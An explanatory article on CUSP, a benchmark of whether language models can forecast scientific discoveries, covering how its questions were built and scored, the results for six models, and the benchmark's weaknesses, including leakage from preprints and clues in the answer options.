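# CUSP: a test of whether AI models can forecast scientific discoveries

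## What CUSP asks, who made it and what it reported

CUSP (Cutoff-conditioned Unseen Scientific Progress) tests whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can forecast scientific discoveries. It was created by researchers at the University of Oxford, Stanford University, the Allen Institute for AI and the company Sakana AI. In *Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 advances already reported in journals, in AI papers or on public leaderboards into 17,429 questions and tested six models on them. On advances that came after its training data ended, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right 49.1% of the time about whether a stated result would be achieved by a given month, slightly worse than a coin toss. When asked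 to name the month a result would appear, it answered 9.5 months too late on average.

The other five models were worse at picking methods, but they too beat 25% on the four-way choice and stayed near 50% on the yes/no questions. All six predicted that advances would come later than they did. The median error ranged from four months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to more than two years for OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

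### What it means to forecast a discovery

A forecast is a statement about an outcome that the forecaster cannot yet know, definite enough that someone can later mark it right or wrong. Discoveries are hard to forecast in this sense because a precise description of a discovery gives much of it away. CUSP avoids this problem by describing the result in most of its questions, so the model only has to judge whether it will be achieved, by what route or when. The model never has to come up with the discovery itself, so "forecasting" has a narrower meaning here than usual.

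Another test, Scale AI's *SciPredict*, describes the set-up of a real experiment and has models predict the outcome, which is nearly the reverse of CUSP. PreScience, a data set from Ai2 (the Allen Institute) of about 100,000 AI papers, lets models use one year of papers and scores their predictions about the next year's papers.

All three tests have a model predict outcomes that are already known but came after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing or almost nothing. This avoids waiting months or years for real outcomes. GPT-5.4's cutoff is August 2025, so it has to forecast the result of a December 2025 paper that the person marking the test can already read. Commercial forecasters also use this method. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes startups that give their systems snapshots of old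 data, rerun past questions and learn from the mistakes, which no human forecaster can do.

This method has two weaknesses. First, information from after the cutoff can still reach the model, through a web search or through training data that doesn't stop cleanly at the cutoff. Second, whoever writes the questions already knows the answers. CUSP starts only from advances that did happen, so its makers had to invent the cases in which the right answer is "no".

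They wrote four types of question:

- A yes/no question states a result and asks whether a method will achieve it by a given month. In more than half of these the makers raised a number or added a condition, so that the source paper no longer supports the claim, and marked "no" as the answer to the altered claim.
- A method-choice question describes a problem and a result and asks which of four approaches will produce it.
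- A proposal question describes only the problem, and the model has to propose a method of its own.
- A date question asks for the month and year in which the result will become public.

One example in the paper shows how the question types fit together. In August 2025 GLM-4.5, a language model of limited size, reached high scores on tests of tool use, competition mathematics and software repair. Wu and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1, a model whose training data ends in July 2024, whether any method would reach those scores within that size by August 2025. R1 correctly answered yes, with a stated confidence of 70%, and correctly answered no to a stricter version of the claim. Given four possible approaches, it picked the right one, a design that switches on only part of the network at a time. It then predicted that the result would come in July 2026, eleven months later than it did. The paper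 singles this case out as a success. R1 usually did worse, and it got 48.1% of the yes/no questions right over the whole set.

### Chance, trivial baselines and calibration

The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A trivial baseline is a rule that needs no knowledge of the subject, such as giving the same answer every time. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and the right answer to 57 of them is "no", which is close to the mix in CUSP. Random guessing would get about 50 right, while always answering "no" would get 57. A model that gets 54 right therefore does better than chance but worse than the trivial baseline.

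Calibration is a separate matter: it is the agreement between how sure a forecaster claims to be and how often the forecaster is right. Let a model attach a confidence to each of those 100 answers. It claims 80% on 60 of them and gets 30 right. It claims 55% on the remaining 40 and gets 20 right. In the first group confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 percentage points, in the second by 5. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

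0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20

Zero would be perfect. Wu and colleagues compute it in the same way, with ten bands of confidence.

A model can be well calibrated without being a useful forecaster. For example, one that guessed at random on yes/no questions and always claimed 50% confidence would have a calibration error near zero. The six models had errors between 0.16 and 0.31 on these questions. Over all events, GPT-5.4 claimed about 70% confidence on average and was right half the time. On method-choice questions, GPT-5.4 (0.033) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.022) were well calibrated, while the other four had errors of 0.2 or more. The stated confidence of the two strongest models is therefore a useful guide to their accuracy on method-choice questions but a poor guide on yes/no questions.

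### The people and the models

CUSP is mainly an Oxford and Stanford project. Junchi Yu of Oxford conceived the study, and Sean Wu, also of Oxford, assembled the data and ran the experiments. Wu and Pan Lu of Stanford contributed equally. The three coauthors from the Allen Institute and Sakana AI advised on the analysis and the design of the evaluation. Some accounts put Sakana AI first, perhaps because the company is known for automated "AI scientists".

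The team tested three closed models and three whose weights anyone can download. The models' cutoffs matter because CUSP's events run from January 2024 to March 2026, and the share that happened after the cutoff differs by model. The scores below come from the first version of the paper and cover all events, both before and after each model's cutoff, which is why GPT-5.4's scores differ from those at the start of this section.

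| Model | Developer | Knowledge cutoff | Months of events after the cutoff | Method choice (chance 25%) | Yes/no | Average date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 7 | 81.9% | 49.9% | 17.4 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | January 2025 | 14 | 72.4% | 51.3% | 15.7 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | July 2024 | 20 | 59.4% | 48.1% | 17.9 months late |
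| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | June 2024 | 21 | 47.1% | 51.8% | 27.5 months late |
| LLaMA 3.3 | Meta | December 2023 | 27 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4.9 months late |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | October 2023 | 27 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 35.9 months late |

Scores on method choice differ by nearly 40 percentage points between the best and worst models. Yes/no scores hardly differ, and GPT-4o has the highest despite having the oldest cutoff of the six. The date scores are the least reliable for ranking the models. LLaMA 3.3 has the best date score partly because it places so many of its answers around the middle of 2025, where many of the true dates happen to fall.

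None of the six models that Wu and colleagues scored is a leading model in December 2026. They mention a newer one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which set a record on a test of computer use in May 2026, but they don't give it a score.

There is some evidence that newer models forecast better, at least outside science. Hindustan Times reported that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting world events, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. One of the questions was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The best of these systems combine models from several companies and gather their own data, whereas the models in CUSP's main test answered without a web search. The Metaculus win therefore does not show how a 2026 system would score on CUSP, but it is a reason not to treat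 CUSP's numbers as a limit on what AI can do.

### Two versions of the paper, and what the press made of them

The paper went online in May 2026 as *Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence*. By mid-July it had a new title, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, along with a new abstract and a different emphasis. Both versions use the same 4,760 events and 17,429 questions. The most important change for anyone quoting a number is which events the headline scores cover. The first version pools events from before and after each model's cutoff, and the second reports the later events separately. As a result, GPT-5.4's score on method choice falls from 81.9% to 79.2%, and its average date error falls from 17.4 months to 9.5. The second version's scores are better to cite for forecasting, since a model may have read about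 events from before its cutoff.

The new abstract also drops two claims. The first was that the models did about equally well on events before and after their cutoffs. This finding is awkward for a test of foresight, because a model that does no better on results it may have read about than on results it cannot have read about must be failing at something besides prediction. The second was that the shortfall in forecasting grows for highly cited advances. The evidence for this was thin, at least for GPT-5.4, because the most-cited group included only one or two events after the model's cutoff for each type of question.

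A summary on the DAIR.AI Academy site, *Forecasting Scientific Progress with AI*, mixes the two versions. It prints the second version's abstract under a shortened form of the first version's title. Beside the abstract, it lists the first version's findings, including both claims that the second abstract leaves out.

Reports on CUSP began to appear within weeks of its first version. *Can AI Predict Which Scientific Ideas Will Succeed?* (2026), a short post published on a personal site on 29 May, is broadly accurate but adds that "scaling up training data" does not close the gap. Wu and colleagues did not test this. They trained no models, but gave existing ones web search, with and without a limit on page dates.

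Two more important errors are in the wording of a 22 July report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ научился объяснять открытия, но не предсказывать их* (2026). Its figures for the main results match the second version, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's 69.9% on method choice and 52.6% on yes/no questions. The headline means "AI has learned to explain discoveries but not to predict them", but GPT-5.4's 79.2% on method choice does not show that it can explain discoveries. GPT-5.4 selected a mechanism from four short descriptions, one of which was correct. To explain a discovery, it would have to say why the mechanism works, which method-choice questions do not test. The models also could not reliably produce the mechanism without the list. On proposal questions, GPT-5.4's average match score, which measures how closely a proposed method resembles the one in the paper, was 3.3 out of 10.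 The scoring guide describes a 3 or 4 as roughly the right area without the key specifics.

The article is also wrong to say that all 4,760 events happened after the models' training data ended. That is true of only two of the six models, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. The paper's supplement gives the same impression by describing CUSP as requiring models to predict discoveries "that emerge only after a strict knowledge cutoff date". GPT-5.4 answered 6,411 yes/no questions, including those with altered claims, and 4,577 of them concern events from before its cutoff. Its answers could count as forecasts only on the other 1,834, or 29%.

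## How published papers were turned into forecasting questions

The date CUSP assigns to an event determines whether an answer counts as a forecast. Wu and colleagues also had to decide which papers to include, how much of each paper a question could reveal, and what would count as a correct answer.

### Choosing and dating the events

About three quarters of the candidate events came from three journals: 2,113 from *Nature*, 1,039 from *Science* and 495 from *Cell*. The rest concern AI. They are 763 papers from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and vote for papers, 297 papers from weekly lists of top AI papers, and 59 records from leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a benchmark. The events span 27 months, with an average of 176 a month.

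For the natural sciences, Wu and colleagues wanted results that had passed peer review, so they took nothing that existed only as a preprint (a paper that its authors post online before a journal has reviewed it). For AI papers they relied on popularity instead. They ranked the Hugging Face papers by this score and kept the highest of each month:

upvotes + 5 × citations / (age in months + 1)

A paper with 100 upvotes and 60 citations after 11 months would score 100 + 5 × 60/12 = 125. Dividing citations by age reduces the advantage of older papers, which have had longer to gather them.

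A language model then read the abstracts and rejected those without a concrete, checkable result. One rejected abstract, from *Science* in February 2026, described how elephant whiskers change from a thick, stiff base to a thin, soft tip. The model rejected it on the grounds that the abstract gave no concrete experimental result or measurable quantity. The written criteria are looser, since a biology paper can also pass by identifying a mechanism or showing something for the first time. If the whisker decision is typical, CUSP leans towards quantitative results.

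Journal papers often appear online as preprints months before the journal publishes them, so a model could have been trained on a result before its official date. The team therefore searched publication databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, along with the main preprint servers, and gave each event the earliest date they found.

Biology (1,234 events) and AI (1,141) together make up about half of the final set. Medicine follows with 746, then neuroscience (403), materials science (375), physics (359), environmental science (235) and chemistry (203). The remaining 64 events are in other fields. An average over all of CUSP therefore mostly reflects biology, medicine and AI.

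### From an abstract to a set of questions

The next step was to split each abstract into a problem, an approach and a result. One example is a December 2025 *Nature* study of the mu opioid receptor, the protein through which morphine and fentanyl relieve pain. These drugs can also suppress breathing, sometimes fatally. According to the University of South Florida's *USF Health researchers seeking better, safer alternatives to current opioid drugs*, the study found that the first step in the receptor's chain of signals can run backwards and that some drugs favour the backward direction. Two new compounds strongly favour it. At doses too low to have an effect of their own, they increased the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without suppressing breathing any further.

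Here the problem is that painkillers also suppress breathing. The approach is to use compounds that favour the backward reaction, and the result is more pain relief without further suppressing breathing.

Wu and colleagues told the model doing the splitting to leave out any name coined in the paper. A model with an early training cutoff would not understand such a name, and a model trained on the paper might recognise it. They also banned established names from the description of the approach, so CRISPR, for instance, becomes an RNA-guided system for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Names of public benchmarks stayed in the results, because a score means little unless the reader knows which test it comes from.

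GPT-4o then wrote the questions, using different combinations of the three parts for each type. A yes/no question uses the result and the month but not the approach. For the opioid study, it would ask whether a method will increase the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl by December 2025 without further suppressing breathing. That claim has no number to raise, so altering it would mean adding a condition, such as the compounds not affecting breathing even at high doses. The answer would then be "no", because the University of South Florida reports that the compounds do suppress breathing at high doses.

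Results with numbers are easier to alter. One CUSP question about thin films that block electromagnetic interference is whether a method will reach about 70 decibels of shielding at a thickness of 1 micrometre and about 80 at 1.9 micrometres by October 2025. In the altered version, the shielding figures are 75 and 85 decibels.

A method-choice question uses all three parts, and each of its four options has at most 20 words. For the opioid study, the right option would describe compounds that favour the backward reaction, and GPT-4o would have to write three wrong ones. Wu and colleagues instructed it to make the wrong options so plausible that an expert with a PhD would struggle. Their printed example is about AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other biological molecules fit together. The right answer is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it step by step. The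 three wrong options are also real families of methods, including graph neural networks and transformers.

A date question gives the result without the month. A proposal question gives the problem and the month in at most 60 words and asks the model to describe a method and a plan for carrying it out.

For the proposal question on the opioid study, GPT-5.4 proposed modelling how the receptor behaves over time, together with the G protein that passes on its signal and the nucleotides, small molecules that switch this protein on and off. It suggested fitting the model to biosensor data and then using it to design candidate drugs. This is close to the right part of the mechanism, because the backward reaction involves the release of one of these nucleotides, GTP. But its core idea is a general programme of modelling and search, whereas the study reports one particular property that some compounds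 have. The study came out four months after GPT-5.4's cutoff, so this was a real forecast.

### Checking the questions

GPT-4o wrote 23,771 questions for 4,766 candidate events. Wu and colleagues then used xAI's Grok-3 to compare each question with the abstract it was based on, so that GPT-4o would not judge its own work. For yes/no questions, Grok-3 checked whether the claim matched the abstract and was specific enough for a third party to settle. For altered claims, it checked whether the change was large enough that the abstract no longer supported the claim. For method-choice questions, it checked the problem, the right answer and the wrong options separately. For proposal questions, it checked only the description of the problem, because these have no single right answer. In all, 6,342 questions failed these checks.

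| Question type | Written | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method choice | 4,766 | 4,128 | 87% |
| Proposal | 4,707 | 4,135 | 88% |
| Yes/no, original claim | 4,766 | 2,755 | 58% |
| Yes/no, altered claim | 4,766 | 3,656 | 77% |
| Date | 4,766 | 2,755 | 58% |
| Total | 23,771 | 17,429 | 73% |

Original yes/no claims failed most often, and when one failed, its date question was dropped too, because both depend on the same result. Of the original claims, 65% of those from *Science* papers passed, compared with 46% from Hugging Face papers and all 59 from leaderboards. For at least 901 events, an altered claim passed although the original had failed, so "no" is the right answer to more than half of the yes/no questions.

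Ten people, mostly graduate-level researchers, checked a sample by the same criteria. Wu and colleagues report high precision for every question type, so people would also have kept most of the questions that Grok-3 kept. On average, Grok-3 was stricter than the human checkers. For example, one question GPT-4o wrote was whether a method would cut the computing resources used for a model's step-by-step reasoning by 30% while losing less than 2% of its performance. Neither number was in the abstract. Grok-3 removed the question, but the human checker kept it.

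Grok-3 also made mistakes. It kept a method-choice question about achieving "superior performance" on speech tests, although it was told to reject results with no measurable criterion. This time the human checker removed the question.

The ten checkers had expertise in AI, materials science and chemistry, but half of CUSP's events are in biology, medicine or neuroscience. This probably matters little for yes/no questions, which mostly require comparing a sentence with an abstract. It matters more for the wrong options in method-choice questions, because only someone who knows the field can tell whether an option is a plausible alternative. Grok-3 also had to judge using only information in the abstract, so it could confirm that the abstract did not support a wrong option, but not that the option would have failed.

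### How CUSP scores the answers

Method-choice answers are simply right or wrong. GPT-4o always listed the right option first, so CUSP shuffles the four before a model sees them.

Yes/no answers are also marked right or wrong, but the reported overall scores do not match the paper's description of how they are calculated. Wu and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of a model's accuracy on original claims and its accuracy on altered claims, so that a model cannot gain by favouring one answer. GPT-5.4 got 63.5% of the original claims and 39.7% of the altered claims right, which averages 51.6%, but its reported score is 49.9%. That figure is its share of right answers over all 6,411 questions, which gives altered claims more weight because there are more of them.

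The difference is small for GPT-5.4 but changes the ranking of the models. If the two accuracies count equally, LLaMA 3.3, which nearly always answers yes, rises from last place (45.3%) to second (51.2%). GPT-4o, which usually answers no, falls from first (51.9%) to 47.8%. No model is far from 50% under either calculation, so the main finding stands, but the ranking on this question type means very little.

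For date questions, the score is

exp(−0.1*d*)

where *d* is the error in months, early or late. An exact answer scores 1. An error of three months scores 0.74, six months 0.55, a year 0.30 and two years 0.09. A model that dated the opioid study to December 2026 would therefore get 0.30, as would one that dated it to December 2024.

The score falls steeply at first as the error grows and then levels off, so it rewards a model for being very close some of the time. Suppose one forecaster gets one date exactly right and misses another by two years, while a second forecaster misses both by one year. Both have an average error of 12 months, but the first scores 0.55 and the second 0.30. Similarly, in the first version of the paper, GPT-OSS-20B beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on date score, 0.300 to 0.239, even though its predictions were 27.5 months late on average and Claude's were 15.7 months late.

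Proposals are harder to grade because many different methods might solve the same problem. CUSP grades them with another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which can search the web. The grader first checks for leakage by listing every named system, data set or paper in the proposal and finding when each became public. If a name first appeared after the cutoff and the model being tested could not have invented it independently, the proposal gets no score.

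GPT-5.4-mini also rates each proposal from 0 to 10 for match, specificity, novelty and feasibility, and the overall score is the average of the four. GPT-5.4's plan for generating whole software repositories, one of its best proposals, got 8 for match, 6 for specificity, 6 for novelty and 8 for feasibility, for an overall score of 7.

The match score thus makes up only a quarter of the total, so a detailed, feasible plan can do fairly well with the wrong method. GPT-5.4's overall average was 5.04, although its average match score was 3.3. According to CUSP's main text, the match score measures whether a proposal addresses the stated problem, but GPT-5.4-mini was instructed to judge whether the proposal describes the approach used in the published paper. A good solution that nobody has tried would therefore get a low match score, which makes sense for a test of forecasting but less so for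 a test of scientific ability.

To check GPT-5.4-mini's grades, three researchers graded 60 proposals, 20 each, using the same scoring guide. The correlation between their overall scores and GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Wu and colleagues call this "practically meaningful agreement", which seems to overstate it. The researchers' scores differed from GPT-5.4-mini's by only 0.75 points on average, but the proposals came from GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, which seldom score above 5, so there was little room for a large gap. A narrow range of scores also tends to lower a correlation, so we can't infer much from this comparison about how well GPT-5.4-mini grades stronger proposals. No two researchers graded the same proposal, so we also can't tell whether people would have agreed with one another more than they agreed with GPT-5.4-mini.

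### Where information can still leak

Removing coined names makes it harder for a model to recognise a paper it was trained on, but the questions still contain the exact results. A model trained on the paper about shielding films could recognise it from the figures of 70 and 80 decibels. CUSP therefore has to rely mostly on dates to prevent models from recalling results instead of forecasting them, and at least two of the examples in the CUSP paper have dates that look wrong.

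The first is a study in which a team of AI agents designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. CUSP asks for a method "by July 2025", and Stanford University (2025) confirms that *Nature* published the study on 29 July that year. But the study was already available as a preprint, *The Virtual Lab* (2024), which has an identifier from November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ends between those two dates, so CUSP would count the model's answer as a forecast even though the preprint may have been in its training data. The oversight is surprising because James Zou of Stanford is a senior author of both the nanobody study and CUSP.

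The second example is EchoPrime, a system that interprets ultrasound videos of the heart. The CUSP question calls for a method by November 2025, three months after GPT-5.4's cutoff. But *Video CLIP Model for Multi-View Echocardiography Interpretation*, a paper from April 2025, already cites EchoPrime and describes how it works.

A likely cause is that the team looked up dates by DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. A preprint usually has a different DOI from the journal article, so the search finds the earlier version only if a database has linked the two. Two cases can't show how common the problem is, but more than three quarters of the events come from journals, many of them in fields where preprints are routine. Such errors would tend to make the models look better than they are at forecasting events that supposedly came after their cutoffs.

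In the leakage check on proposals, GPT-5.4-mini must pass any proposal that contains no names, without searching the web. This protects a model that has correctly predicted a method, since a good forecast should resemble the paper. But a model can also get full credit by remembering a published method and describing it in general terms.

### What the selection leaves out

CUSP includes only successful projects, and every date the models have to predict falls within the same 27 months. A funder choosing between proposals, by contrast, has to consider many projects that will fail or produce something minor.

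The successes are also unusually prominent. *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* favor surprising results, which may be harder to foresee than ordinary ones. In AI, the Hugging Face ranking uses votes and citations gathered only after a paper appears. Models might therefore score higher or lower on routine research than they do on CUSP. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect how they selected events.

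Using only abstracts allowed thousands of papers to be processed in the same way. But an abstract leaves out most of a paper's conditions and secondary results, so a claim that goes beyond the abstract may still be true of the full paper. This also limits method-choice questions, where the right option is a short paraphrase of an approach that the abstract may describe in a sentence or two.

GPT-4o both wrote the questions and was one of the six models tested. This is also a weakness, though it doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4o much, since three other models beat it on method choice. The age of its knowledge may be a more serious problem. GPT-4o's knowledge of each field ended in 2023, but it had to write the wrong options for papers from as late as 2026. The right option came from the new paper, so a model with a later cutoff might sometimes pick it because it looks more up to date than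 the other three.

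## Choosing the right method and proposing one

The models did best on CUSP when they had to pick a method from four options. When they had to propose a method themselves, it seldom matched the published one. Some gap is to be expected, because recognising a good idea is usually easier than having one. Its true size is uncertain, because the options may hint at the answer and GPT-5.4-mini, which grades the proposals, may grade some of them wrongly.

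### Scores and confidence on method-choice questions

On events after their cutoffs, the six models got between 43.4% and 79.2% of the method-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Model | Right, events before the cutoff | Right, events after the cutoff | Average stated confidence, all events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 79.2% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2% | 69.9% | 72% |
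| DeepSeek R1 | 61.9% | 58.9% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | no such events | 53.0% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.7% | 46.6% | 84% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | no such events | 43.4% | 82% |

The four models with events on both sides of the cutoff scored only three to six percentage points lower on events after it. This may be because they reason from general knowledge of a field and don't just remember particular papers. It could also be because the wording of the questions contains clues to the answers, which would help equally before and after the cutoff.

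Average accuracy across the six models and all events was 66% in environmental science, 64% in biology, 54% in AI and 50% in chemistry. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that models recognise technical approaches better in some fields than in others. There is little sign of this in GPT-5.4, which scored 82% in each of biology, AI and chemistry. Most of the difference comes from weaker models such as LLaMA 3.3, which scored 52% in biology but 33% in both AI and chemistry.

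Confidence varied much less between models than accuracy did. DeepSeek R1 had the highest average confidence of the six, at 91%, but was wrong four times in ten. LLaMA 3.3 averaged 82% confidence but only 43% accuracy. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had average confidence close to their accuracy, which is why their calibration errors are so low.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The Brier score helps to show whether it is higher. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Wu and colleagues report it for a random subset of 500 events. On the later events in that subset, Claude got 72% right and had a Brier score of 0.202. Stating 72% confidence every time would have given the same score (0.72 × 0.28 = 0.202), so Claude's confidence was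 right on average but didn't help identify its mistakes. GPT-5.4 scored 0.133, slightly better than the 0.148 it would have got by always stating 82%, though on only about 100 questions.

### What a correct choice shows

The AlphaFold 3 question is which approach will, by May 2024, predict far more accurately how proteins interact with small molecules, DNA and RNA, and how antibodies bind their targets. GPT-4o wrote all four options, including the correct one, under instructions to keep their length, structure and tone the same. Each option is 12 to 14 words long, so length, at least, doesn't reveal the answer.

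Only two of the six models, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, would have had to forecast the answer to this question, because the other four have cutoffs after May 2024. One of the wrong options is also hard to call wrong. It describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and Wu and colleagues credit transformers with helping to make AlphaFold possible. An expert could reject that option only by guessing which part of the system the question's author had in mind.

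The question about opioid painkillers is a better test because it was a real forecast for GPT-5.4. The correct option describes drugs that make the receptor favour releasing GTP over binding it. It is the most specific of the four, so a model that selected whichever option sounded most like a real paper might well have picked it. GPT-5.4 instead chose drugs that activate the receptor only partly, which it considered the most plausible strategy. It rejected two of the other options because earlier research had found them unreliable. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it tends to fail when the discovery is a new mechanism.

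Two examples are too few to show how often the options give the answer away. The standard check is to show a model the four options without the question. If it still picks the right answer more than 25% of the time, the options contain clues. Wu and colleagues report no such control. Grok-3 checked that the wrong options were plausible, but it had the abstract, so its check doesn't show whether a model could find the answer from the options alone.

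Results from other multiple-choice tests suggest that CUSP's options may give away some answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to find the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. CUSP's wrong options also come from a language model. But the six models had no chance to train on CUSP's options, and without training the small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

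More direct evidence comes from a test that included several of the same models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, after removing those that a smaller Claude model could answer from the options alone. Some models tend to pick a particular letter, so Ovcharov subtracted the score that this tendency alone would produce. GPT-5.4 still gained 10.5 percentage points from the options. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and a larger version of GPT-OSS each gained less than 2, and LLaMA 3.3 gained nothing.

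If CUSP's options were equally revealing, they could explain about a fifth of GPT-5.4's 54-point lead over guessing, and they would exaggerate its lead over the weaker models. The effect could be bigger on CUSP, since nobody has removed its most revealing questions, or the options could instead lower accuracy. When Ovcharov rewrote the wrong options, accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%, which is below chance.

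There are also reasons not to discount the scores too heavily. A model that can exploit clues doesn't necessarily rely on them when it also has the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested 12 older models on 820 commonsense questions chosen to expose such reliance and found none. Some success without the question also comes from real knowledge. The reasoning models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) often worked out what the missing question was. Anyone who saw only the AlphaFold 3 options could do the same, but would still have to judge which approach was most promising.

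So GPT-5.4 probably can recognise promising methods, but its score of 79.2% may overstate this ability. The options-only control would be easy to run and would show which questions models can answer from the options alone. This matters because models score much higher on such questions, as the tests in *BenchMarker* (2026) confirmed. A second control could leave out the stated result, which may itself narrow down the method.

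### What the models proposed

Proposal questions include neither the options nor the result. The average scores below are out of 10 and cover events before and after the cutoffs. Wu and colleagues don't list feasibility scores by model, but readers can calculate them from the other four columns because the overall score is a simple average.

| Model | Match | Specificity | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall |
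|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.30 | 6.21 | 4.91 | 5.7 | 5.04 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.29 | 5.32 | 4.07 | 5.0 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.31 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 5.0 | 3.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.06 | 4.89 | 3.70 | 4.8 | 3.86 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 2.23 | 3.33 | 2.38 | 6.0 | 3.49 |
| GPT-4o | 2.25 | 2.91 | 2.44 | 5.4 | 3.26 |

The overall ranking mostly reflects how detailed and original the proposals are. Apart from GPT-5.4, the models hardly differ in their match scores. Claude and LLaMA 3.3 are less than 0.1 apart, even though Claude did far better at choosing methods. LLaMA's proposals were among the vaguest but scored highest for feasibility, perhaps because they included fewer specifics that could fail.

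From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2 and novelty from 2.4 to 4.9, but the match score rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Wu and colleagues conclude that recent progress has mainly made proposals richer and more plausible, with much less improvement in predicting which approach will succeed.

GPT-5.4's plan for generating whole software repositories is an example of a good match. The problem was that language models write single functions and files well, but their code stops following the design when they have to write a complete program. The published solution, from September 2025, is a "repository planning graph" that records what the software should do, its files and functions, and how data moves between them. A system builds and refines this graph, then generates code from it and tests the result.

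GPT-5.4 proposed a graph of the requirements, file interfaces, dependencies and tests. One model would plan and revise the graph while another wrote the files, with test results feeding back into both. This is the paper's central idea, and GPT-5.4-mini gave it 8 for match. The paper describes two levels of planning, first what the software should do and then how to build it, but the proposal did not separate them. The paper came out a month after GPT-5.4's cutoff, so related ideas may already have been circulating.

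Some high scores are largely due to the question, because a problem statement written from a finished paper can point quite clearly to the solution even when it names no method. GPT-OSS-20B also got an 8 for match on a January 2026 paper, published 19 months after the model's cutoff, about estimating how far away each point in an image is. The question described existing methods as "constrained to discrete image grids", and GPT-OSS-20B proposed replacing the grid with a continuous field, as the paper did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a 7 for a heart-ultrasound model that combines several views and tasks, after a question that gave the problem as "single-view, single-task" models.

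### How far to trust the grades

GPT-5.4-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the researchers' scores, so they account for only about 12% of the variation in them (0.34² ≈ 0.12). With only 60 proposals, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.55. On average, GPT-5.4-mini scored proposals 0.26 points higher than the researchers did. For individual proposals, its scores typically ranged from 1.65 points below the researchers' to 2.17 above. That range is wider than the 1.8-point gap between GPT-5.4's and GPT-4o's average scores.

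Random errors of this kind largely cancel out over thousands of proposals, but systematic errors remain. The most worrying possibility is that GPT-5.4-mini favours proposals written in the style of the larger GPT-5.4. The human check could not have caught this, because the researchers graded no proposals from GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues also report agreement only for the overall score, so the reliability of the match score by itself is unknown. GPT-5.4's one-point lead on match is therefore less certain than its lead on method choice.

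GPT-5.4-mini compared proposals with the published approach, although the main text suggests it compared them with the stated problem. GPT-5.4's average match score of 3.3 therefore means that the model usually proposes a different method, not that it usually fails to answer the question.

The score of 3.3 would be easier to interpret if CUSP also reported the score of a simple alternative, such as a proposal written for another problem in the same field. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar comparison for AI papers. Models were given the earlier work that a paper built on and asked to write its title and abstract. Another model then scored the similarity to the real paper from 1 to 10, agreeing with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10. Submitting one of the earlier papers scored 4.3, compared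 with 4.7 for GPT-4o and 5.6 for GPT-5. The two scales aren't interchangeable, but the comparison shows that a middling score can be only slightly better than making no prediction.

### Why a good proposal can miss the published method

Most research problems have more than one reasonable solution, and a short question rarely narrows them down to one. Which approach gets published first may depend on a laboratory's equipment or on what its members already know how to do. Suppose a problem has five equally good solutions, and a proposal scores 8 if it hits the published one and 2 if it doesn't. A forecaster who knew all five but had to pick one at random would average

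0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2

which is almost exactly GPT-5.4's match score. GPT-5.4 may not be anywhere near that good, but the average alone can't rule it out.

The question itself also seems to limit the scores. GPT-5.4's overall score was the same for papers it might have read in training as for later ones, and even an open web search, which could turn up the paper itself, raised its average only to 5.7. A low score is therefore weak evidence of poor foresight.

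CUSP also compares each proposal with only one paper, although another team may have solved the same problem in the way the model suggested. The scoring prompt in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) gives more detail by rating similarity to a later paper separately for the research question, hypothesis, method and experiments. A proposal with the right hypothesis but a different experiment would then get credit for the hypothesis.

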